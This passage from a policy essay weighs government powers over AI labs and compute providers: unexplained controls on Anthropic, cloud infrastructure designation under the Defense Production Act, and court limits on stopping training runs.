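Public orders can also be mistaken or abusive. Anthropic complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls and that they followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The timing does not prove that the decision led to the controls, but without published reasons outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous flaw or pressuring a company they distrusted.

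Some separation proposals would increase the government's power over AI labs. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft exceptions would let a supplier refuse to serve a company that the government has listed as a national security risk. If a cloud law copied this exception, officials could remove a lab's right to equal service by listing it. Providers could still choose to serve the lab, but few would want to offend the government.

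Ramzanali's bill would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure. He says this would allow the government to use the Defense Production Act, for example to allocate cloud capacity for defence. An independent compute provider would then be less able to refuse a government that wanted to misuse AI. If the same government could also order a lab to cooperate, it would control both the lab and the compute provider despite their separation, much as the President controlled both the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces.

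The power to stop a run is less dangerous than the power to demand compute, because stopping a run cannot by itself make a model do anything. Officials could still use it to silence a company or help its competitors. Lawmakers could limit the agency to temporary stops, and require it to give a court its reasons within days and get the court's approval for longer ones. Judges with security clearance could review secret technical evidence. A different body should have the power to allocate compute in an emergency, so that officials who can stop one lab cannot also give its chips to another.
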